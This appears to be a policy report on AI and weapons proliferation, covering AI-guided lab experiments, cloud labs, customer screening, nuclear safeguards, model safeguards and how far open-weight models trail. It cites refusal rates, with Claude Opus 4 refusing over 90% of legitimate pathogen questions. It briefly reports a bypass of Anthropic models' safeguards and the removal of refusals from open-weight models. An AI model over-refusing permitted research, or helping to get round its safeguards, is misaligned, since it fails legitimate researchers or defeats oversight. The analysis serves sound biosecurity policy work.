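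The agents were better at explaining past experiments than at choosing new ones. Together they met 47% of the criteria about what something was, but only 21% of those that required a choice or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. This is a serious weakness for an adviser, since a team that chooses the wrong experiment may lose weeks waiting for an uninformative result.

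Reilly and colleagues then took five important decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing the agent to evidence it already had without giving the answer. With these hints, GPT-6 Astra got all five right. Its score rose from 20% to 75% in one case, but only from 35% to 40% in another. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the model has the necessary knowledge but doesn't reliably use it.

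But the people who wrote those hints knew the right answer. An experienced biologist would often know which piece of evidence to point to, but a novice would not. If the result holds up over more than one run per task, it illustrates why experts may get more from the same model. The weakness could disappear quickly, though, because developers might train a model to look for the neglected evidence itself.

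*LabBench* has no score for human experts working under the same conditions, so it is hard to say how bad 41% is. The grading also favours the original laboratory's choices, though others may have been just as sensible. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce more data of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models need it.

### The trials still to come

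By early December 2026, nobody had published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, or a comparable laboratory trial with experts. A repeat would show whether the better advice found in the reanalysis helps beginners finish the tasks. It would need more participants or easier tasks, because another trial with nine successes would leave most of the same questions unanswered.

The trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost to develop. One of its organisers, writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, says that money is not the main obstacle to running such trials. The organiser proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run before every release are accurate.

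Trials with experts would test the weapons specialists' forecast directly. They will be harder to design, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no agreed way to score research that nobody has done before.

A trial may also come too late to influence a release. If the trial shows that a closed model helps novices much more than expected, the developer can still tighten its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that for copies people have already downloaded, so METR's proposal to release first and test in depth later would not work for those models.

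## Do robotic laboratories remove the need for skilled hands?

The beginners in the Active Site trial had to do the laboratory work themselves, however good their advice was. In a robotic laboratory, machines do much of that work, so someone who has never learned to keep cells alive or measure a tiny volume of liquid might still be able to get an experiment done.

A person or an AI model first proposes what to test. Software checks that the machines can do it and writes instructions for each one. Robots then measure out liquids, move samples between instruments and keep them at the right temperature. The instruments return data, which the person or model uses to choose the next round of tests.

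Many laboratories own a few robots and use them for repetitive steps, with their own scientists in charge. A remote laboratory, often called a cloud lab, sells experiments to outside customers. The customers design the experiments through a website and either send in samples or use the laboratory's supplies. In a closed loop, an AI model chooses each round of experiments based on the results of the last, whether the machines are in-house or remote. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) note in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* that some people use "cloud lab" and "self-driving laboratory" for the same thing.

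### A better cloning method, tested by hand

In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested improvements to a standard method of cloning DNA, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria to be copied. Scientists at the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio carried out the changes and uploaded the results. The final version produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

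Most of that gain came from the step of getting the DNA into the bacteria, which did not use the loop. GPT-5 made a single batch of 13 suggestions for that step, and the scientists picked the best, which gave a 36-fold gain. GPT-5 also spent five rounds improving the joining step, learning from the results each time, and made it 2.6 times as efficient. The result is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-5 has useful ideas than that it learns well from experiments.

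The first tests also measured each suggestion only once. When the scientists repeated the eight best reactions from the joining step, many showed smaller effects. A fully automated laboratory could be misled by lucky results if it used them in the next round without repeating the tests.

Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that follows instructions in plain English. When the robot ran both the standard method and one of GPT-5's early improvements, the improved method did 2.1 times as well, close to the 2.4-fold gain that people had measured. But the robot produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. OpenAI suggests that it needs to handle liquids more precisely, control temperature better and reproduce more of the finer points of handling cells. The tenfold loss matters little for comparing methods, but it would matter to anyone who needed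 the product.

### Six months in Ginkgo's laboratory

OpenAI then connected GPT-5 to a remote laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of a test protein by 40%. The full paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives the cost as $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published method.

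That comparison is indirect, because the $698 figure comes from another team's published results rather than from a test of that team's mixture in Ginkgo's laboratory. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access, data-analysis tools and the other team's paper. But Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the cell extract and the DNA that went into every mixture, so nobody can tell how much of the saving was due to GPT-5.

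The $422 figure also comes from small tubes that people handled, not from the robots' plates. The same mixture made about 3 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.3 in the plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid in the plates. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made enough of only six to see in a standard test.

People did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols the machines followed, prepared and loaded the supplies, and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 requested. Early on, repeated tests of the same mixture gave results that varied by more than 40%, which could have ruined the project. GPT-5 flagged the variation in its notes. The staff then tested the ingredients by hand and changed several stock solutions, some of which were too concentrated for the machines to measure accurately or were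 forming solid particles. Typical variation fell to 17%.

Of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed over the six rounds, two had basic flaws, including one in which a unit-conversion error left only two sugars. But software had already rejected designs that broke rules people had to write, and to allow for rejections, the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed. The low error rate therefore reflects both the model and the software. Without those rules, the model would presumably have wasted more plates.

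### AutoDNA in Shanghai

Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have since given AI more control of the machines. In their laboratory, AutoDNA, AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a demonstration in which AutoDNA stored a digital message in DNA and recovered it. All the demonstrations used DNA or related molecules, without living cells or animals.

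| Work | OpenAI's cloning test | OpenAI and Ginkgo | AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing or planning experiments | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | AI agents, from a person's request |
| Preparing supplies | People | People | People |
| Doing the experiments | People, with a robot repeating part of the work | Robots, with people running the tests in tubes | Robots, with people helping after some breakdowns |
| Judging results | GPT-5 | GPT-5, with people tracing faults | People, for at least some results |

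Turner notes that AutoDNA still depends on human expertise, but the person requesting an experiment doesn't have to supply it. A proliferator that uses a remote laboratory therefore needs fewer experts of its own, because the company already employs them, while one that buys its own robots has to find the experts itself. Nobody has tested how much a novice gains from not having to supply the expertise.

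### Can skill become a file?

Supporters of robotic laboratories argue that these labs turn tacit knowledge into code that people can copy. Once a procedure works, its code contains every movement and waiting time, and anyone with the same machines can run it. Freethink's *Cloud labs are the "ghost kitchens" of science* quotes a scientist who had often failed to reproduce published experiments, but could repeat one in a cloud lab by copying and pasting it.

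This argument is better than the claim that an AI model can explain everything an expert knows. Experts can't put all of their skill into words, but an engineer can automate a task without a full description of it. If an instruction to handle a liquid "gently" is too vague, the engineer can try different speeds until the experiment works, then save that speed.

The file is still only part of what makes the experiment work. Ginkgo's robots also needed a good cell extract and stock solutions that suited their equipment, and moving a mixture from a plate to a tube changed its yield tenfold. At Stepnogorsk, adapting the anthrax process to a new site took three years. A remote laboratory avoids that problem for research, since every customer uses the same site. But Brockmann and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone could use a cloud lab for military-scale production without detection.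 A weapons programme that wanted large quantities would therefore eventually have to produce them elsewhere, and would need people who could adapt the process.

Bajema and Zarka also found that automation "creates new tacit knowledge requirements rather than eliminating them". Someone has to recognise when a strange result comes from the machine rather than the biology, as Ginkgo's staff did with their stock solutions. In-house robots can be of little use without such people. *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that visitors to biology laboratories are sure to see idle robots. But some of the new work can be done remotely, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests.

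Customers of remote laboratories need some experience too. According to Brockmann and colleagues, they still have to know what an experiment should achieve and where it is likely to fail. They also can't watch it in person, which makes mistakes harder to catch early. A good AI adviser could help with the planning, probably more now than when Brockmann and colleagues wrote in early 2025. It would help less with problems that the instruments don't record.

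### The time that robots could save

Robots could speed up physical experiments, which advice alone can't. The ability to test ideas matters more as AI makes them easier to generate. In a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 24% named physical experiments and data collection as the main thing holding back their work, the most common answer. 41% had a larger backlog of untested ideas than before, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026).

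A robotic laboratory saves time mainly by running many tests at once. Most of Ginkgo's plates had to sit for about 20 hours, which no robot could shorten, but each plate held 78 different mixtures. Robots could therefore save months for a team that needs to try thousands of combinations. They would save much less time if each experiment depends on the result of the last, particularly if each one takes weeks.

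For now, closed loops are also rare outside a few well-chosen problems. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) describes the evidence for them in medicine as "still often anecdotal", because tests there are slow and expensive and often give unclear answers. Cell-free protein synthesis was unusually suitable because the test protein glows, so an instrument can measure the result automatically, and because a failed mixture costs little.

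### Biology, chemistry and nuclear materials

Current machines are best at moving small amounts of liquid between standard containers, which is a large part of molecular biology. They are much worse at handling living organisms, which vary and may need constant attention. Dangerous pathogens also require special containment, which Bajema and Zarka list among the limits of cloud labs.

Sources seem to disagree about whether chemistry or biology is easier to automate. Bajema and Zarka say that automated chemical synthesis lags behind automation in biology, because reactions need complex conditions and safety precautions that still require people. DeepTech, summarising the Google and MIT report, says that laboratory automation is still concentrated in fairly standardised chemistry and gets much harder with complex organisms. They can both be right if machines handle routine reactions and DNA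 in a tube well, but hazardous chemicals and living things badly. A chemical or biological weapons programme would need a lot of the work that machines do badly.

Such a programme would also need far larger quantities than the Ginkgo project used. That project produced almost 150,000 measurements in six months, each from a reaction of about 20 millionths of a litre, or about three litres of mixture in total. That is plenty for finding a good recipe, but not for production.

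Little of this applies to nuclear weapons, whose main obstacle is still fissile material. No remote laboratory sells enrichment, and a state can't overcome that obstacle by running thousands of tiny experiments at once. Robots may help a state make ordinary components, but that is factory automation rather than laboratory work.

### How many people can use one

Estimates of the number of remote laboratories, or cloud labs, differ because counts include different things. RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page lists an April 2025 overview of 15 cloud labs worldwide. But *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says most of these are internal facilities that an outside scientist couldn't use. It names only three main companies that sell access: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. Strateos has been moving towards installing its software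 in clients' own laboratories.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported that an experiment at Emerald cost $25 on average, and raised the concern that such low prices would give many more people access. But according to the forum post, Emerald's contracts reportedly start at over $250,000 a year, so a customer would have to run at least 10,000 experiments a year to bring the average down to $25. Such a contract suits a drug company testing thousands of molecules, but not someone who wants to do one unusual procedure a few times. For that kind of job, the post presents contract research organisations, where people do the work for clients, as the greater concern.

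Access to robotic laboratories is getting easier, at least for legitimate researchers. In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its laboratory of more than 70 instruments to customers through a website. A scientist can describe an experiment in ordinary language, and an AI agent immediately estimates whether the machines can do it and what it would cost. Customers still have to work with the company to get a new procedure running.

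The US government is also paying for access to robotic laboratories. In July 2026, the National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a cloud lab that will make and test proteins, DeepTech reports. In October, officials broke ground on a facility at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that will let researchers use automated tools for free (Stiffler 2026, *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access*). Once public laboratories like these open, price will be less of a barrier, and access will depend more on how the laboratories choose their users.

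### Who checks the customers

A remote laboratory can check both the customer and the experiment. Customers usually have to give personal and payment details and name the company or university they work for, and Brockmann and colleagues report that at least some providers also screen the experiments. This screening works best when an order includes a pathogen or chemical on a control list. Judging the purpose of unfamiliar research is much harder, and small companies may have no one trained to do it. Brockmann and colleagues also expect customer checks to hinder non-state groups more than states.

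In 2019, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that providers might not know what experiments their customers were running. The forum post is more reassuring. According to it, staff discuss each procedure with the customer and would ask awkward questions about a dangerous one. Either way, the laboratory has the information, because its machines can't run an experiment without instructions. Detecting misuse depends on a person or a program checking those instructions for signs of it.

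Export controls cover only part of what cloud labs do. A company may need a licence to send a listed pathogen or precursor to a laboratory abroad, or to receive one back. But governments wrote these controls mainly for goods, and a cloud lab mostly sells a service and sends back data. Brockmann and colleagues found that states disagree about whether letting a foreign customer use controlled software online counts as an export. They recommend that governments write guidance for cloud labs and contact the labs directly, since many new biotechnology companies don't know the rules apply to them.

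The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write regulations for screening DNA synthesis. According to a summary by BillTrack50, companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or that make the equipment for it, would have to check both orders and customers. A remote laboratory that only runs experiments doesn't clearly fit that description. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no action on the bill beyond its introduction.

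Even so, DNA screening would protect remote laboratories indirectly, because many experiments need synthetic DNA. The forum post recommends that these laboratories also screen the DNA they receive and the procedures they run, and calls for standards and laws to enforce such checks nationally and, ideally, worldwide. The history of DNA screening suggests this could take a while. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces that history back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and describes the measures since then as a series of reactions.

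### An old chokepoint or a new one?

A small group without skilled members would need less practical skill if it used a remote laboratory, but it would have to get past a company that knows who its customers are and what they have ordered. The machines also record every step, leaving evidence that an amateur working alone at home would not. These records could help investigators, although Brockmann and colleagues warn that proving a customer's intent could be difficult. As long as there are few providers and they check their customers carefully, remote laboratories may therefore be easier to control than the spread of ordinary laboratory skills.

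States, however, can build their own robotic laboratories and staff them with experts. China already has AutoDNA, and both China and Singapore have biofoundries, which are automated centres for engineering organisms. An American company's customer checks don't affect research in another state's laboratory. Export controls can still cover some of the equipment, but simpler robots are widely available. According to the forum post, some liquid-handling machines cost about $16,000 and can run on free software, but their owners still need to understand biology.

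Control over remote laboratories could also weaken as the laboratories improve. Much of today's protection comes from staff having to talk to each new customer and understand the experiment to make it work. Companies want to remove that delay because it also deters legitimate customers. If AI agents take over these conversations, someone will have to design them to flag the requests that an experienced biologist would have found suspicious.

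## Do detection and limits on AI access offset the gains?

A remote laboratory that checks its customers may identify a proliferator as well as turn one away. Export controls can also expose proliferators by pushing them towards middlemen whom intelligence agencies can sometimes follow. AI could help those agencies find traces of a weapons programme, but it could also help the programme leave fewer of them. Forecasters disagree about which effect will be larger. In the model by Allison and Herzog, concealment eventually overtakes detection, whereas Montgomery expects better monitoring to offset much of what proliferators gain.

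### Finding buyers in trade records

Every international shipment produces paperwork, and data companies sell much of it. A bill of lading, for example, lists the sender and receiver. But bills of lading don't identify cargo as nuclear weapon parts, and customs product codes are so broad that a controlled item can share its code with many harmless ones. An article in WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, therefore proposes using machine learning to look for transactions that don't fit the usual pattern.

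The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, spent two years testing such methods with C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates security threats using public data. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes three approaches.

Analysts searched for Pakistani organisations with possible links to the country's nuclear programme without using machine learning. They began with 55 that the American or Japanese government had already linked to the programme, identified the foreign companies that supplied them, and then looked for those companies' other Pakistani customers. This produced 3,080 new names, and the US government later put at least six of them on its Entity List, which restricts exports to suspected proliferators. Sharing a supplier is weak evidence of involvement, so the analysts had to do much more work to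 decide which names deserved attention.

The second approach used machine learning to recognise known companies even when their names were spelled differently. It also used addresses, goods and trading partners. The software doubled the number of shipments that analysts could link to known companies and saved them about 200 hours. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments it flagged 46, and analysts found only two false alarms after an hour of checking. They circulated a report on one lead within two days of the cargo's arrival, which was too late to stop the shipment at sea. The software was also poor at finding companies that nobody already suspected.

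For that, the team used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and tries to reconstruct it. They trained it on trade records that excluded companies with reported links to weapons programmes, so it learned to reconstruct ordinary shipments accurately and made larger errors on unfamiliar ones, which analysts could investigate. It produced 50 leads from 4.3 million records, and the US government added at least four of those companies to the Entity List during the project. Another lead, a company half an hour from an enrichment site, had no recorded trade with any known suspect, so the first approach would have missed it.

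Four listings out of 50 leads is a promising result, since officials may have had good reasons not to list some of the others. But Arterburn and colleagues couldn't measure how many proliferators the software missed, because nobody has a complete list of proliferators. They also don't establish whether officials listed the four independently or acted on the project's findings.

False alarms are a major problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose 43 of the 4.3 million shipments were illicit, and software caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Analysts would have to find about 39 real cases among 43,000 false alarms. Flagging only the most unusual shipments would make the list manageable but let more of the illicit ones through.

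Arterburn and colleagues suggest that it may one day be impossible for a proliferator to evade detection. Ernest Moniz, NTI's co-chair and a former US energy secretary, said in Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021) that the method had "enormous deterrent value". But in the same article, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that proliferators who knew about the technique could change their behaviour, and that the study had not clearly shown that the benefits outweighed the costs.

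Trade records are most useful against states that buy specialised parts abroad, as Khan's customers did. They would reveal much less about a state that used ordinary materials at home to build the basic centrifuge Kemp describes. If AI helps more states design and make their own parts, trade records will become less useful for detection.

### Cameras, satellites and inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2025 its inspectors made almost 3,000 checks in the field, and the agency had about 1,400 cameras in place and obtained over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). AI can help the agency's staff decide what to look at first.

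The clearest figures come from Euratom, whose inspectors do similar work in the European Union. They used to review hours of camera footage in which almost nothing happened. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that the inspectors train to recognise periods of possible activity. The tool cut the number of events needing close review in a six-month period from 700 to 11. The centre, which developed the tool, says it still spots everything that matters, but gives no error rate, and one missed diversion of nuclear material could matter more than all the hours saved.

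Cameras watch only the sites a state has declared. The IAEA looks for secret sites by using machine learning on satellite images and scientific publications, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Satellites can also detect heat from reactors or enrichment plants. Allison and Herzog say early tests that combine heat images with AI are promising, but automatic detection remains difficult because states deliberately hide the signs.

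There is little public evidence of how accurate this software is. Experts at a January 2025 workshop recommended that the IAEA develop its own benchmarks for satellite analysis, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025). The Oak Ridge report adds that AI could be used to fake the images.

Nuclear programmes are easiest to detect when they are producing fissile material, which is also the stage where AI helps least. Allison and Herzog point out that producing the material takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. AI may help with design work, which satellites can't detect, but the state still has to produce the material. This is a reason to doubt that better AI advice would make a whole nuclear programme much harder to find. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, which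 don't need such conspicuous plants.

No software can replace access to a site, because even the best software can't tell from an image of a truck what is inside it. When the IAEA lost access to Iran's nuclear sites, it turned to commercial satellite images. According to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify*, these showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but the agency could not confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium. Inspectors are normally supposed to verify highly enriched uranium every month.

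Even if inspectors return, they may not be able to reconstruct what happened while they were away. An article from Georgia Tech calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge" and gives the example of North Korea, where outsiders had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data after the country expelled inspectors in 2009. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond Access* (2026) argues that the real test of safeguards is how well they work when inspectors can't reach a site or the data stop arriving.

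### Do agencies adopt the tools too slowly?

Allison and Herzog expect detection to fall behind partly because governments tend to upgrade it only after a crisis. The exposure of Khan's network, for example, led to new ways of combining trade and shipping data. Between crises, useful software may go unused for years while agencies test it, argue over sovereignty and commercial secrets, or fail to act. Meanwhile, proliferators can use any commercial AI on sale.

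American export enforcement fits this description. Nextgov's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say* (2022) described a December 2022 think-tank report that urged the Commerce Department to use AI and blamed the department's old technology on chronic underfunding. More than three years later, Senator Jim Banks wrote in his office's *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that "antiquated" software had held back the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces most export controls.

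Banks gave the example of Huawei, which had arranged to obtain millions of chip components from the Taiwanese company TSMC through another firm. BIS found out only after a private company that takes chips apart alerted TSMC. In that case the bureau mainly lacked data, which a better algorithm would not have supplied. Banks was arguing for new purchases and asked the bureau what software it already used, so his letter is not a full audit. In June 2026, an amendment before the House Rules Committee proposed $25 million a year to modernise the bureau's systems.

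Safeguards inspectors seem to have adopted AI faster than BIS. By January 2025, the IAEA was using AI to review footage and prioritise open-source information, and by May 2026 Euratom was introducing its video tool across the EU. Neither agency appears to have needed a new crisis to act. Both already had the footage and the right to use it, so they mainly needed a quicker way to review it. BIS would have to buy data, replace old systems and find the money.

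Agencies may therefore adopt AI quickly when it speeds up a job they already do, and slowly when it requires new data or powers. Two examples are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the rare, sudden improvements in Allison and Herzog's model describe export enforcement better than they describe video review.

Some delay in the IAEA's adoption of AI is also sensible, because a state accused of cheating will want to know the evidence, and a software flag would not be enough. The IAEA workshop concluded that AI can't replace analysts and inspectors or recommend the agency's findings, and it listed security, computing and staffing among the limits on AI's use.

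### Keeping weapons help out of reach

AI companies can also refuse to help proliferators, or detect their requests. Governments have begun to control access to models. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models after someone found a way past their safeguards, and the company shut off access, according to Techdirt's *export controls*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that access returned on 1 July.

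Developers mainly use three kinds of safeguard. They train a model to refuse harmful requests. They run separate programs that screen conversations, block dangerous ones and help staff find accounts to ban. They can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so the model never learns it.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, with the separate biological filter switched off. The model outscored every virologist who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. In about 22 hours of conversation with three experienced biologists, it usually answered dangerous requests with general ideas and withheld practical details. SecureBio concluded that this probably limits how much the model helps novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from the general ideas. SecureBio did not systematically test how well the safeguards would withstand a determined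 user.

Strict safeguards also get in the way of legitimate research, because a virologist working on a vaccine could reasonably ask many of the same questions as an attacker. On SecureBio's test of practical work with dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. The test version of GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%, though the public version might block more because its filter would be on.

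*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that developers concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus. Chemical weapons require different technical steps, so a model that passes safety tests for viruses may still be unsafe for chemistry. Hersman and Nelson also say that states and organised groups get too little attention. If Bajema and Zarka's specialists are right that capable states gain most from AI, then the safeguards are strongest against the people who gain least.

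Hersman and Nelson want companies and governments to share more of what they know. Companies can see suspicious users, as Anthropic's misuse report showed, while governments have classified intelligence about weapons programmes. A company might overlook a question about an ordinary pump, which could be important to an agency that already suspected the person asking.

### How far open-weight models trail

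Refusals and screening depend on the developer keeping control of the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor every user, ban people or withdraw the model. Users can often remove the model's trained refusals too. The protection from closed models therefore lasts only until an open-weight model becomes equally useful.

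Researchers measure the delay by how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open one. On general benchmarks it is short. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put it at about three months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that it averaged four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the delay on another general index fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

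The delay is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of partly assembled furniture, a skill a little closer to the help someone might want in a workshop.

| Estimate | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
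| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier post on LessWrong, found a delay of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Even a short delay can mean a large difference in ability. The best closed model solved nearly twice as many of the physics problems set by Chandra and colleagues as the better of the two open-weight models.

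No comparable estimate exists for general-purpose models in biology, and there seems to be nothing close for chemistry. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025–2026* reports that Boltz-1, an open-source program that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, came out six months after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, but one pair of specialised tools is not enough to establish a typical delay. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) forecasts that the gap in biology will widen, because companies will have data that open developers lack. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields.

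### What a few months are worth

In cybersecurity, a few months' lead can be valuable because defenders can use the best closed model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get an open model that is just as good. But weapons programmes take years, and governments can't repair a chokepoint with a software update.

In the hypothetical ten-year programme, missing knowledge accounts for three years and AI makes that work five times faster, so having AI from the first day cuts the total to 7.6 years. If the programme had to wait seven months for an open-weight model and did its knowledge work unaided in the meantime, it would finish about five and a half months later, after roughly 8.1 years. The delay would prevent only about a fifth of the 2.4-year saving.

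A delay could matter more if it affected a small group that planned to act within months, or if governments used the time to prepare. For example, they might tighten DNA screening after a closed model showed a dangerous new ability. But they would have to move much faster than American export enforcement has.

Developers of open-weight models can protect them by filtering the training data. The resulting gap in the model's knowledge stays with every downloaded copy, unlike a ban or a screening program. SecureBio built BioTIER, a set of 542 test prompts, partly to help developers decide what to exclude. The set separates a small amount of potentially catastrophic information from the much larger body of biology that science needs.

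Filtering training data is more promising for specialised facts than for general skill. A developer could leave out papers on making a virus more dangerous, but not the physics, coding and engineering that customers pay for and that the missile builders in Yemen wanted. Nearly every leading open-weight developer would also have to take part, because a proliferator needs only one good unfiltered model. American policy has so far done little to encourage this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the government's voluntary review of advanced models leaves out open ones.

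A proliferator with a downloaded model still needs computers to run it. In November 2026, a rule from BIS (2026) extended American controls to remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The rule could hinder a state that wants to train its own model or run thousands of agents at once, but it would do little to stop someone from asking one model for advice. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

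Skilled users are harder to obtain than computers. Most of the beginners Active Site tested failed even with the best models then available. A small group that downloads a model would face the same problem, and may have nobody who can recognise a wrong answer. A state with competent engineers would not have this problem, and could probably get the computers too.
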